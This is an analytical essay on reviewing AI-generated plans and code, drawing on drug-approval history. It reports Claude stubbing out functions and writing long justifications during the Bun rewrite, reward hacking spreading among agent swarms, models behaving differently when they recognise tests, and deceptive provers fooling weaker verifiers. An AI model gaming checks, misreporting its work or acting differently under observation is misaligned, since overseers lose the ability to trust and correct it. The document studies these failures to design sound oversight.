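When an AI system writes both a program and the statement to be proved about it, the proof may establish almost nothing. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, repeated another group's method, in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a programming language with its own proof checker. On a set of simple coding tasks, the checker accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. But 94.7 percent of the accepted programs did not state what the result should be, and only 1.9 percent connected the proof to a definition in the specification. The checker had confirmed some properties, such as that the programs would finish running, but someone who saw only the 99.1 percent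 figure would probably have assumed it had confirmed much more.

Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own method, which rejects any proof that doesn't refer to the specification. On two sets of tasks, 11 and 15 percent of the programs that passed still failed hidden tests. In their example of how this can happen, a program is supposed to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result not be negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3 and 7 meets that specification.

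The approver of a proof therefore has to read the specification and decide whether it describes what people want. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, writing specifications has become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells help with specifications, but the Dafny results support their claim. Reading the specification is much less work than reading the program, and non-specialists can sometimes do it. *libshrincs* (2026) is a program for a digital signature scheme that might protect Bitcoin from quantum computers, with proofs written mainly by language models. Its developer wrote a tutorial that teaches people to review the definitions without knowing the proof language.

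Some requirements can't go into a specification. For example, nobody has formally defined an email that customers won't find insulting. Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that someone has to state a property before it can be verified, and that TLA+, a popular language for describing system designs, can't express some useful properties.

Translation is an exception because the original program serves as the specification. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, AI models translated 1,276 statements from a textbook into another proof language and proved that each translation matched the original. The models completed 97 percent without help. People did six of the hardest in about two working days, and the models then finished the rest. *lf-lean* estimates that the job would have taken one person more than two and a half years by hand.

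### The Bun rewrite

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner had to decide whether to accept a translation that came without such a proof. Sumner created Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs that gets more than 22 million downloads a month. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig and had frequent memory bugs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude took 11 days to translate it into Rust, a language that prevents many such bugs. At the busiest times about 64 copies of Claude were working at once. The translation added more than a million lines, far too many for one person to read before approving them.

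Several kinds of evidence stood in for reading the code. The most important was Bun's existing test suite, which makes nearly 1.4 million checks on one platform. The suite was written in a third language, TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version exactly as it had tested the old one. Sumner accepted the translation only when it passed every test on six platforms, and he made sure that the tests had run and that nobody had skipped or deleted any.

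The Rust compiler's checks came closer to a proof. The compiler won't build a program that breaks certain rules about memory, and it initially reported about 16,000 errors. About 4 percent of the finished code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler doesn't enforce all of those rules.

Sumner also tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. At least two further copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the changed code, without the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. One reviewer noticed that a piece of code would free the same memory twice, although it looked plausible and compiled cleanly. Sumner read a lot of the code too, mainly to check that the reviewers were catching real differences.

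The work cost about $165,000 in computing at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. But most of the evidence was easy to get only because Bun's developers had spent years writing tests for other reasons. A company with few tests could pay the same for such a translation and have little idea whether it worked.

The tests missed at least 19 new faults, all since fixed. In one, an instruction that updated a list was inside a check that Rust leaves out of release builds, so the fault appeared only in the users' version. In another, Claude never replaced a temporary number it had put in, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects.

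Nineteen faults are few for a change of this size, and the new version also fixes 128 old ones. Bun's developers could tolerate the nineteen because they could repair each one after a user reported it, and because accepting the code was a separate decision from releasing it. A hospital replacing the software in its infusion pumps would need much stronger evidence.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so some readers will want to discount this account. Part of it is easy to check. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in a copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, has the opposite interest. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) remembers Sumner as moving fast and taking on problems too early, which led to mediocre engineering. Anyone can run the test suite, so an approver doesn't have to rely on reputation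 and decide which of them to believe.

### Spreading the cost of a test

A drug trial that costs $50 million adds $5 per patient if ten million people take the drug. If a plan runs only once, the whole cost of testing it falls on that one run. The trial's result also applies to later patients, whereas rehearsing one plan may provide little information about the next.

The shop can get around this by spending money on things that many plans can share. If it pays $40,000 to build a realistic copy of its systems, each rehearsal costs $500, and a rehearsal saves $2,000 on average by stopping harmful plans, the copy pays for itself after 27 plans. For a single plan, the rehearsal would have to save more than $40,500. An agent that proposes several plans a day reaches 27 within a couple of weeks, so the copy makes more sense for AI systems than it did for people who made a few changes a year.

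Tests of things that must always hold, such as the total number of loyalty points, are the easiest to share. Tests specific to one plan are harder to justify, and it is sensible not to require any for many plans that use few resources and can be reversed.

### Plans that nobody can rehearse

The effects of some plans depend entirely on how people react. If an agent proposes announcing a price rise, the company can't test the announcement on a copy of its customers or take the news back. It could try a new refund policy on a few customers first, but an announcement usually reaches everyone at once.

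It helps to check the mechanical part of such a plan separately, with a dry run that shows who will get the message, whether the links work and whether the prices match those in the shop. These checks catch many embarrassing mistakes, but they don't show whether customers will leave.

To gauge how customers will react, the company could show a draft of the announcement to a small group in confidence, or ask an AI model to play various customers. The reactions it gets either way are surrogate endpoints. People in a discussion group aren't paying the new price, and simulated customers may react differently from real ones. The company can test the simulation on its own past announcements by checking whether it identifies the ones that drew complaints. It should use announcements that got no public attention or that came after the model's training ended, because the model's training data may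 otherwise include the outcome.

A scored record of predictions is most valuable here because there is so little other evidence. Without one, the decision depends on the judgement of somebody who knows the customers well.

### Persuading instead of testing

Drug companies are good at persuasion, but a well-written application doesn't change how many patients died in the trial. An AI agent may be able to win approval for a plan just by writing persuasively. If its developer trains it to get plans approved, the training rewards a convincing explanation as much as a convincing test, and the explanation takes less work to produce.

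Something similar happened with Bun, although nobody had deliberately trained for it. When Sumner asked for all the components to compile, Claude replaced some of the functions that had errors with stubs, which compile but do nothing. It also began adding suspiciously long comments explaining why its workarounds were acceptable. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, and the problem stopped within hours.

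The rule was good for that project, but it addresses only a symptom. An agent under more pressure might learn to leave out the comment and keep the stub. Bun's test suite was a second defence, because an empty function would usually fail it.

Someone designing an approval step for AI plans can copy Bun's reviewers by having the approver look at the results before reading the rationale. The testing software should fill in those results so that the agent can't choose how to describe them. A developer who trains an agent on its plans should reward what happened after approval and give no credit for approval itself.

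A company can also measure how much polished writing sways its approvers. It would write a plain rationale and a polished one for each of several plans with known flaws, then send the two versions to different approvers. If the polished versions are approved more often, the company should shorten the rationales that approvers see or remove them.

### Approving a class of plans

No company can demand all this evidence for every small action. The obvious solution is to approve a class of plans once, after proper testing, and let later plans of the same kind go ahead. Reviewers can then focus on unusual plans, which also addresses Forrester's complaint about boards that review every change regardless of risk.

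Coding agents already work like this. *Permission prompts* describes a tool that searches a user's past sessions for clearly safe commands that keep causing interruptions, such as listing the files in a folder, and suggests which ones to approve permanently. This is sensible for commands that only read information. Treating a user's past approvals as proof of safety would be much riskier, because users approve almost everything.

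People who define their own classes tend to make them far too broad. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule for commands, and that share was growing by about a percentage point a week. Many of the rules let the agent run any Python program, which is practically the same as letting it do anything. The automated checker now ignores rules that broad.

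Classes can also grow one step at a time. Suppose the shop has approved merging accounts with the same email address. The agent then proposes merging accounts with the same name and phone number because that plan resembles the first, and later accounts with the same surname and address because that plan resembles the second. Each step looks small, but the third plan would merge the accounts of different family members. If every plan keeps 95 percent of the previous plan's features, the twentieth successor may keep only 36 percent of the tested plan's features. The FDA's 510(k) route for devices has the same weakness.

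To prevent this, the shop should compare each new plan with the one it originally tested, never with the latest one it approved. It should define the class by limits that software can check, such as the number of accounts, the fields that may change and whether a backup can restore them. The approval should also expire after a fixed period or number of plans, because the systems around the plan change even when the plan doesn't.

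### A submission for one plan

The form below is for merging the duplicate accounts. The shop fills in the last column before the agent starts work, so nobody can relax the standard after seeing the results. The shop doesn't require a full proof, because the script will run only once and the most important requirement, that both accounts belong to the same person, has no formal definition.

| Item | What the shop receives | Grounds for refusal |
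|---|---|---|
| Action | Merge up to 12,000 pairs of accounts on Sunday night, using one fixed version of the script | The script has changed since the tests |
| Purpose | Give each customer a single login; duplicates now cost about $3,000 a month in support | A reversible step, such as linking the accounts, would do as well |
| Harm that the shop can't undo | Strangers may see each other's orders and addresses | The rehearsal reveals a permanent effect that the agent did not list |
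| Predictions | A 95 percent chance of fewer than 20 complaints in 30 days | No prediction, or 6 or more of the agent's last 30 at this level were wrong |
| Dry run | Every pair and every field that would change | Any wrong pair in a random sample of 300 that the shop draws |
| Rehearsal | A log of a full run on last night's copy, including outgoing email, and of restoring the old accounts | Any change or email missing from the dry run, or any difference after restoring |
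| Other people's tests | Results of the finance and privacy teams' existing tests, which the shop runs itself | Any test that fails, or that someone has skipped or altered |
| Independent repeat | A second list, from another developer's model that has not seen the first | The plan still includes a pair that only one model found |
| Enforced limit | A database rule that blocks changes to accounts with an open dispute | The script can switch the rule off |
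| Earlier attempts | Every previous version of the plan and its results | A missing attempt, or three failures that no person has investigated |
| Earlier approvals | The merge of accounts with matching email addresses, for information only | The agent cites it in place of a test |

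## Checking the applicant's evidence, and the expertise this takes

The form for merging accounts protects the shop's customers only if its results are true and someone chose the right tests. Whoever wrote the form had to know that a merge might send an email to an address that a former partner still reads. The strongest objection to relying on forced testing is that applicants produce whatever evidence gets them approved, so requiring evidence may achieve little unless a competent person writes the requirements and checks the results. If so, making applicants run tests would barely reduce the expertise needed for review.

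The drug cases support part of this objection. Checking the evidence sometimes took little more than access to the records and the patience to read them, but at other times only a specialist could have seen what was missing.

### Failed trials that looked like successes

To get a drug approved in the United States, a company has to give the FDA the results of all its phase II and phase III trials, but it has more choice about what it sends to medical journals. Turner and colleagues used this difference to measure how far the journals misled their readers, in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008). They compared the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with the journal articles on them and found the gap described earlier, with 94 percent of trials positive in the journals and 51 percent in the FDA's files.

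The FDA had judged 36 of the trials negative or questionable. Of these, 22 never appeared in a journal, 11 appeared in articles that made them look positive, and three appeared as failures. The drugs' average effect was 32 percent larger in the articles than in the FDA's data.

A failed trial can look like a success because researchers measure many outcomes. The company names one as the main outcome before the trial starts, but if the drug fails on it, the published article can lead with another that came out well. With ten unrelated measures, each with a 5 percent chance of looking good by luck, a useless drug has about a 40 percent chance of doing well on at least one. The FDA's reviewers had the original plan and could see the switch, as could anyone else who compared the plan with the article.

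Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. This time journals reported 47 percent of the negative trials accurately, up from 11 percent, and exaggerated the drugs' effect by half as much. In between, companies had come under pressure to register trials before starting them, and a 2007 law had required them to report results.

The sample is too small to prove that these rules caused the improvement, but one of the drugs, vilazodone, suggests that registration matters. The FDA counted two positive trials of the drug and five negative ones. Only the two positive trials appeared in journals, and they are also the only ones for which the paper gives registry numbers.

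### The reviewer who noticed the problem with Vioxx

The FDA's reviewer saw signs of danger in the Vioxx application before the agency approved the drug. Psaty (2004), an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, went through the record for a Senate committee. Merck had run 58 studies with 5,771 patients, but most were short, and only about 750 people had taken either of the two lower doses for more than a year.

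In the six-week studies, 12 of 1,631 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 1 of 412 on placebo. The rate was three times as high on Vioxx, but with only 13 events, chance would produce a split at least that lopsided about 23 percent of the time. The FDA's medical officer wrote that a larger database was needed to determine whether Vioxx raised the risk. The agency approved the drug in May 1999 without waiting for one.

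Merck had meanwhile started VIGOR, a trial of 8,076 people with arthritis, to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than an older painkiller, naproxen. The trial's plan did not list heart problems as a safety outcome. The results arrived in December 1999 and confirmed the benefit for the stomach. But patients on Vioxx had heart attacks at a rate of 0.74 per 100 patients a year, compared with 0.15 for those on naproxen.

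Merck explained the difference by saying that naproxen protects the heart. Naproxen would have to prevent about 80 percent of heart attacks to account for the whole difference. Psaty points out that Merck's own scientists had expected aspirin, which doctors prescribe for this purpose, to prevent only 25 to 30 percent.

Interpreting VIGOR correctly therefore required knowing roughly how well aspirin works. The later trial on colon polyps needed much less interpretation, because it compared Vioxx with a placebo. There were 1.08 heart attacks or strokes per 100 patients a year on Vioxx and 0.48 on placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug. Choosing a good comparison takes expertise, but it can reduce the expertise needed to interpret the results.

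### Rereading the rosiglitazone trial

After outside researchers linked the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to heart attacks, a trial called RECORD became key evidence about the drug's safety. The trial, which had 4,447 patients and was sponsored by the drug's maker, GlaxoSmithKline, had found no overall increase in cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions. But doctors and patients knew who was taking which drug, and the FDA's advisers worried that investigators had missed some heart attacks and deaths.

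Researchers at Duke University went back through the forms and found deaths that nobody had recorded. Kapczynski credits the FDA with this work, but the agency's role was to order GlaxoSmithKline to commission it. The Pink Sheet's *Avandia Trial Re-Adjudication Beyond FDA’s Abilities, Agency Officials Say* (2013) reports that the FDA had only part of the information it would have needed to do the job itself.

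*Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) describes the method. A computer program scanned the trial's data for signs of a death, heart attack or stroke, and staff read the case forms, including the free-text notes. The program found 2,052 suspected heart attacks, and the staff found another 49. Doctors who did not know which drug each patient had taken then decided which events were real.

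The team found 20 deaths missing from the original report, 12 among patients on rosiglitazone and 8 among those on other drugs. Most happened after the study's closing date. The overall result hardly changed. The rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths on rosiglitazone was 0.95 times the rate on the other drugs, compared with 0.93 in the original analysis.

The FDA then eased its restrictions on Avandia. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, said that "our level of concern is considerably reduced", according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013).

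The rereading was good evidence that the company had reported the trial fairly, but it could not make the trial more informative. The doctors thought they had enough information to classify only 45.5 percent of the deaths. For heart attacks alone, the confidence interval ran from a 20 percent decrease to a 59 percent increase, which still included the 43 percent increase that had raised the alarm in 2007. MDedge reported that Thomas Marciniak, an FDA reviewer who disagreed with the agency's conclusion, argued that RECORD's design was inadequate and its results unreliable. A program can search for missing deaths, but it takes some statistical judgement to see that an honest trial may still not answer the question.

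### Getting the full reports on Tamiflu

By 2009 the United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of the flu drug Tamiflu, and several governments believed that it prevented complications and hospital admissions. Most of these claims came from a 2003 article that pooled ten trials by the manufacturer, Roche. The Cochrane Collaboration, a network of researchers who review medical evidence, had also judged the drug largely favorably. Then an outside researcher raised doubts about some of the unpublished trials.

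Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012) report in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* that Cochrane asked Roche for the full reports, and that in December 2009 Roche promised them "within the coming days". It supplied about 3,200 pages, a fraction of the total, and over the next year and a half gave a series of reasons for withholding the rest. One was that the reviewers already had all the detail they needed.

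After four years and a public campaign by a medical journal, the reviewers got the data and reversed their finding. Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, but the trials did not show that it kept adults out of hospital. Hanula, Bortolussi-Courval and colleagues later pooled 15 trials with 6,166 patients and also found no reduction in hospital admissions (*Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, 2023).

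Since 1999, the FDA had doubted the claim that Tamiflu reduced complications. It knew of the same ten trials, concluded that they did not show a reduction, and made Roche say so on the label. But other American agencies kept repeating the claim, and the FDA never challenged them. The European regulator lacked full reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had not asked for them. A reviewer's expertise does little good if the reviewer doesn't request the records or publicize what they show.

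The extra data did not end the argument either. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* describes a Roche-funded analysis that found a benefit only in patients with laboratory-confirmed flu. Cochrane had counted everyone in the trials, which makes sense if doctors will prescribe the drug before a test result comes back. The right group to count therefore depends on how people will use the drug.

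### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

Kelsey refused to clear thalidomide because the application lacked adequate evidence, though people often remember her refusal as foresight. The drug company Merrell applied in September 1960 to sell it as a sedative, and the FDA then had sixty days to object. Kelsey and her colleagues found that the application relied heavily on testimonials and contained too little about how the body absorbs the drug or the effects of long-term use. Each time she told Merrell that its application was incomplete, the sixty days began again.

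In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in a British medical journal from a doctor whose patients had developed numb hands and feet on thalidomide. By May she was asking Merrell for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. She was a pharmacologist who had studied quinine in rabbits and knew that a fetus may not handle a drug the way an adult does. But nobody at the FDA predicted that babies would be born with missing limbs. A German doctor linked these defects to thalidomide in November 1961, from babies already born, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March.

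Kelsey mostly repeated a demand for data. Still, a clerk with a checklist might have accepted Merrell's file, and it took a pharmacologist to see that numb fingers in patients raised a question about pregnancy. Despite her demands, Merrell never supplied a study showing what thalidomide did to a fetus. The evidence came from families in Europe while the drug was still awaiting approval in the United States.

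Kapczynski notes that reformers concluded that the country could not keep relying on heroic reviewers. Although Kelsey withheld approval of thalidomide, Merrell was able to give it to about 20,000 Americans in loosely run trials because companies did not yet need the FDA's permission to test a drug on people.

### Could private certifiers do the checking?

Richard Epstein thinks that many organisations could do this work and that none of them needs the power to ban a drug. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, he proposes letting a drug go on sale once phase I trials have ruled out serious toxicity. The FDA could issue any warnings it liked, but would have to compete for attention with other sources of advice, such as the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which already tells doctors about off-label uses. Epstein guesses that 80 percent or more of cancer cases involve such uses. Like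 Klein and Tabarrok, he cites off-label use as evidence that new drugs could do without large trials.

Kapczynski replies that private certifiers would lack both the data and the money. About half of completed trials are never published in a journal, and only the FDA can demand the unpublished data. The FDA's Office of New Drugs has more than 1,000 staff to review drugs. An insurer that paid for its own reviews and published them would be helping its competitors for free, and it would have a reason to find fault with expensive drugs. Academics get little credit for confirming someone else's results.

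A law could solve much of the data problem by making companies publish what they now give the FDA. Kapczynski favours more openness but argues that outsiders would still need the right to question the company and get answers. A certifier with that right would in effect be a small regulator.

The Tamiflu case partly supports both sides. Outsiders corrected a claim that several governments had accepted, but they needed four years to get the data. The best arrangement is probably an official reviewer who can demand the records and many outsiders who can then read them. Epstein's plan would also no longer require companies to run large trials before selling a drug, so certifiers might have little evidence to assess, even with better access.

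### Slanted evidence from AI systems

An AI agent can slant its evidence without anyone telling it to. During the Bun translation, Claude wrote stubs that compiled like finished functions and used long comments to argue that its workarounds were acceptable.

Agents also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

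If a company uses agents to check other agents, the checkers may accept shortcuts they would take themselves. The company can test for this by planting known cheats in the work and counting how many the checkers catch. Until it has done so, it should not treat ten approvals from copies of the same agent as ten independent opinions.

### Models that recognise a test

Many recent models can often tell when someone is testing them, and some then behave differently. Carpenter and Ezell had already warned that training might teach a model to behave well in tests and not afterwards. Medical researchers face a milder version of this problem, because patients who know which treatment they are getting may report their symptoms differently. Researchers solve it by hiding from patients and doctors which treatment each patient is getting.

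A tester can't hide a test from a model so easily. The model reads everything it is given and may detect that a customer's name looks invented or that a company's files are suspiciously tidy. Using real tasks from past work helps. A tester can also run the same task in several versions, some of which look more like a test than others. If the model behaves worse as the test becomes harder to recognise, the results from the obvious versions make it look safer than it is. The tester must know what the model might detect to design these versions, so this part of testing takes more expertise for AI than for drugs.

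### Whether AI can supply the judgement

An AI system might do the reviewing at a gate that lacks experts, but someone first has to check how good its judgement is. Suppose a company shows a model 100 pairs of plans that experts have compared, and asks which plan in each pair is better. A model that chose at random would match the experts' choice about 50 times, and would have about a 3 percent chance of matching it 60 times or more. If the company tried ten such models, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one would score 60 or more. The company should therefore test the best-scoring model again on new pairs.

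The company also needs to know how often the experts agree with one another, because a model can't be expected to match labels that a second expert would have reversed. The labels are the experts' opinions of the plans, so when a model's answer differs from a label, the model might occasionally be right, but only someone with the experts' knowledge could tell. The company therefore needs experts to find out whether it can trust an AI reviewer, even if the reviewer may save them time later.

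### What each remedy asks of the reviewer

Several remedies make it harder for an applicant to mislead a reviewer, and some require the reviewer to know much more than others.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan fixed in advance | Choosing a flattering measure after seeing the results | Expertise to choose the measure and the comparison, then only a copy of the plan |
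| Register of every attempt | Hiding failures | A register that the applicant can't edit |
| Raw logs | Summaries that leave things out | Time or software to search them, and some idea of what should be there |
| Tests run by someone else | Faked or selected results | A competent tester with enough access |
| Random repeats | Widespread exaggeration | The means to run a test again |
| Debate and prover-verifier methods | Errors in arguments too long or technical to follow | The ability to judge one small step |

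A test plan for an AI model would state which version the tester will use, which tools the model gets, how many tries it has and which score leads to refusal of approval. Choosing these takes skill, but almost anyone can check afterwards whether the tester followed the plan.

A register shows that a test took place, but it often contains little about how good the test was. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* describes how German assessors compared sources by looking for 12 items they needed to evaluate a trial, such as how researchers had assigned patients to treatments. Full study reports gave complete information on 90 percent of the items, registry entries on 51 percent and journal articles on 46 percent. Whoever reviews an AI plan or release should therefore ask for the full record of what the model or agent did, kept on a system that the model or agent cannot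 alter. Software can do most of the searching, as it did at Duke, where the program found about 98 percent of the suspected heart attacks.

Rerunning a random sample of the applicant's tests takes less expertise than any other check. If a developer submits 200 test results and 20 are false, a reviewer who reruns 20 at random has an 89 percent chance of including at least one false result. If only two are false, the chance is 19 percent. Random repeats will therefore probably catch an applicant that exaggerates everywhere but will probably miss one that lies about a single crucial result, so the reviewer should always repeat the few results on which the decision depends. One failed repeat doesn't prove dishonesty, because a model may answer differently each time. A model that passes a test nine times in ten will fail about one rerun in ten, even if the developer honestly reported a pass.

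These checks also strengthen the rule that an applicant with a bad product stays away when applying costs more than the applicant can expect to gain. The rule assumes that a bad product can pass only by luck, but faking a result usually costs less than waiting for a lucky one.

### Letting a weaker judge check a stronger system

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to let people check claims they could not have worked out themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do, and training rewards the winner. If an agent's argument that a plan is safe has 1,000 steps, its opponent has an incentive to point out a wrong one, and the judge then has to assess only that step instead of reading them all.

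In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had two models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. The models could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help.

The verified quotations probably account for much of this result, since they gave the judges facts that neither side could fake. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, got mixed results on tasks where the judge already had the same information as the debaters. A dishonest debater may also build an argument so tangled that its opponent can tell the conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty step.

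Prover-verifier methods train a model to write answers that a weaker one can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues did this with school mathematics problems. In some rounds they rewarded the stronger model for wrong solutions that fooled the weaker one, then trained the weaker one to spot such solutions. As training went on, people with little time became better at judging the honest solutions but worse at judging the deceptive ones. A company that used this method would need to be sure whether its model was writing honest or deceptive answers. Machine-checked proofs avoid this problem because a program checks the proof itself, however persuasive the explanation around it, but they work only for claims that someone can state formally.

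Debate has an advantage over the other remedies because it rewards an opponent for pointing out what the applicant never tested. In 1999, an opponent might have told the FDA that Merck's trials were too small to measure heart attacks. But the agency's own medical officer had told it much the same thing, and it still approved the drug. The judge in a debate would also have to decide whether the missing test mattered enough to wait for, and a non-expert could not settle that by checking one small step.

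### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

The most direct way to get competent checking is to bring in people who already know how to do it. The six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire outside safety auditors. How much the auditors achieve will depend on what they can see and what they may publish.

An evaluator with the same access as an employee can follow up a strange result wherever it leads. If the company and the evaluator agree on a narrower scope beforehand, that scope may leave out the important question, as Merck's trial plans did.

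Developers have reasons to prefer the narrower kind of access. Carpenter and Ezell note that many developers hesitate to share information about their models and may not have written down the details of their internal tests. An evaluator who can question the staff may be able to fill such gaps, which someone who receives only documents cannot do.

The terms for redaction matter as much as access. The company decides what to remove, and a reader can't judge how important a missing passage is. It would help if evaluators could always say publicly that they had objected to a redaction, even when they couldn't say what it covered.

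Evaluators inside a company help most when the company changes a model after the review or runs tests that a regulator never sees. They can also suggest better tests, but their influence comes mainly from what they publish, and they can do nothing about a developer that never lets them in. The FDA, by contrast, can keep a drug off the market until the company answers its questions.

### Which expertise a gate can do without

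Reviewers can confirm much of the evidence by using clerks or software, or by having the test rerun, as long as they have the complete records and a plan that predates the results. This doesn't require them to understand the product better than the applicant does. But reviewers must decide for themselves what to measure, what to compare it with, and whether an honest result still leaves the question open. They must also decide how much risk is acceptable, which is partly a question of values that no test can answer.

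A gate can still get by with few experts, because it can reuse the same list of tests. If a specialist takes an hour to read each plan, 100 plans take 100 hours. If the specialist instead spends two eight-hour days writing tests for that class of plans, the work comes to about ten minutes per plan. Some of the time saved should go to having a second specialist look for harms that all the tests would miss, and to reading the results that surprise the people running the tests.

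Those specialists need authority as well as knowledge. If a reviewer writes that the evidence is not enough to determine whether a product causes heart attacks, the rules should require approval to wait until someone runs a test that can determine this, or until a named official explains in writing why the product should be approved without that test.

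## Approving in steps and requiring evidence after approval

Delaying approval until a missing test is done protects people from a bad product, but it also keeps a good one from them in the meantime. Patients with a fatal disease may die waiting. A regulator can instead grant limited approval, either by letting a company sell its product while it finishes gathering evidence or by letting only a few people use the product at first. American drug regulators have relied mostly on early sale, and companies have often provided the promised evidence late or not at all.

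### Accelerated approval

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992 for drugs that treat serious diseases and improve on existing treatments. The company has to show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size, that the agency considers "reasonably likely" to predict longer life or some other benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefit. The drug gets regular approval if they do, and the FDA can withdraw approval if they don't or if the company is too slow in running the trial.

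Some surrogates deserve much more trust than others. FDA's draft guidance *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024) gives an example at each extreme. Many kinds of drug that lower blood pressure have also reduced strokes, so the agency can accept blood pressure even for regular approval. But a drug that brings down a fever may do nothing to the infection. Most surrogates fall in between. Kapczynski cites a review of twenty years of heart trials, which found that researchers had followed up fewer than a third of the promising surrogate results by measuring patient outcomes. About half of those follow-ups failed to confirm the benefit.

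Early access has still given patients a lot of extra life. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated that about 179,000 people on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, received cancer drugs early through this route between 2012 and 2020, and that they gained about 76,000 years of life in total, at an extra cost to Medicare of $20.1 billion. Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, accounted for 68 percent of the gain. Fewer than half of the patients took a drug that prolongs survival, and 17 percent took one for a use that later lost its approval. The estimate counts only survival, so it leaves out the benefit of drugs that made people feel better without extending their lives.

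### Late and missing follow-up studies

*Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks* (Moore and Furberg, 2014) looked at the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, some by accelerated approval and some by the ordinary route. Companies had made 85 commitments to do further studies, and 50 of these were still unfulfilled in January 2013.

Later figures for accelerated approval alone are better, but many trials were still late. HCPLive describes a study of approvals from 2012 to 2021 in which 54 of the 100 follow-up trials completed or due by September 2021 were late. The companies faced few consequences, according to *Study: Half of confirmatory studies for accelerated approvals are late* (Eglovitch, 2023). The health department's inspector general counted 104 drug applications with unfinished trials (HHS OIG, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications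 Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*). Of these, 35 had trials past their original deadline, four of them by five to nearly twelve years. Public insurance had spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials.

Other evidence is more favourable to the companies. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials*, reports that companies had finished 76 of 88 follow-up trials for drugs approved between 2016 and 2023. HHS OIG concluded earlier that most of the follow-up studies the FDA required between 2008 and 2014 were on schedule. A study can be on schedule and still be years from finishing, which partly explains why these findings differ from Moore and Furberg's. Companies probably finish most of these studies eventually, but patients may take a drug for many years before anyone knows whether it helps them.

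A finished study may not show whether a drug helps patients either. AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) covers 46 accelerated approvals for cancer from 2013 to 2017. After a median of 6.3 years, the FDA had converted 63 percent to regular approval, although only 43 percent had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial. At least nine drugs therefore got regular approval without a confirmatory trial showing clinical benefit. Confirmatory trials often measure another surrogate. For 23 of the 38 drugs in *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, none of these trials had survival or another patient outcome as its main measure.

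A company can avoid the follow-up requirement if the FDA gives it regular approval on a surrogate from the start. Al-Faruque's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (2026) describes a study of 385 cancer approvals over twenty years. Just over a quarter used the accelerated route. The researchers found that in recent years most approvals based on surrogates were regular ones, which did not require a confirmatory trial.

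### Aducanumab

Biogen's drug aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an early analysis predicted that both would fail. The company then analysed fuller data and found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined about 22 percent more slowly than those on placebo, but patients in the other trial had not benefited. In November 2020 the FDA asked eleven outside advisers whether the better trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was unsure.

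The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, through the accelerated route. It relied on the removal of amyloid as a surrogate for clinical benefit, a basis for approval it had not asked the advisers to consider, and gave Biogen until 2030 to report a new trial. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year. Brain scans had shown swelling or bleeding in about four in ten patients on the high dose, though most had no symptoms.

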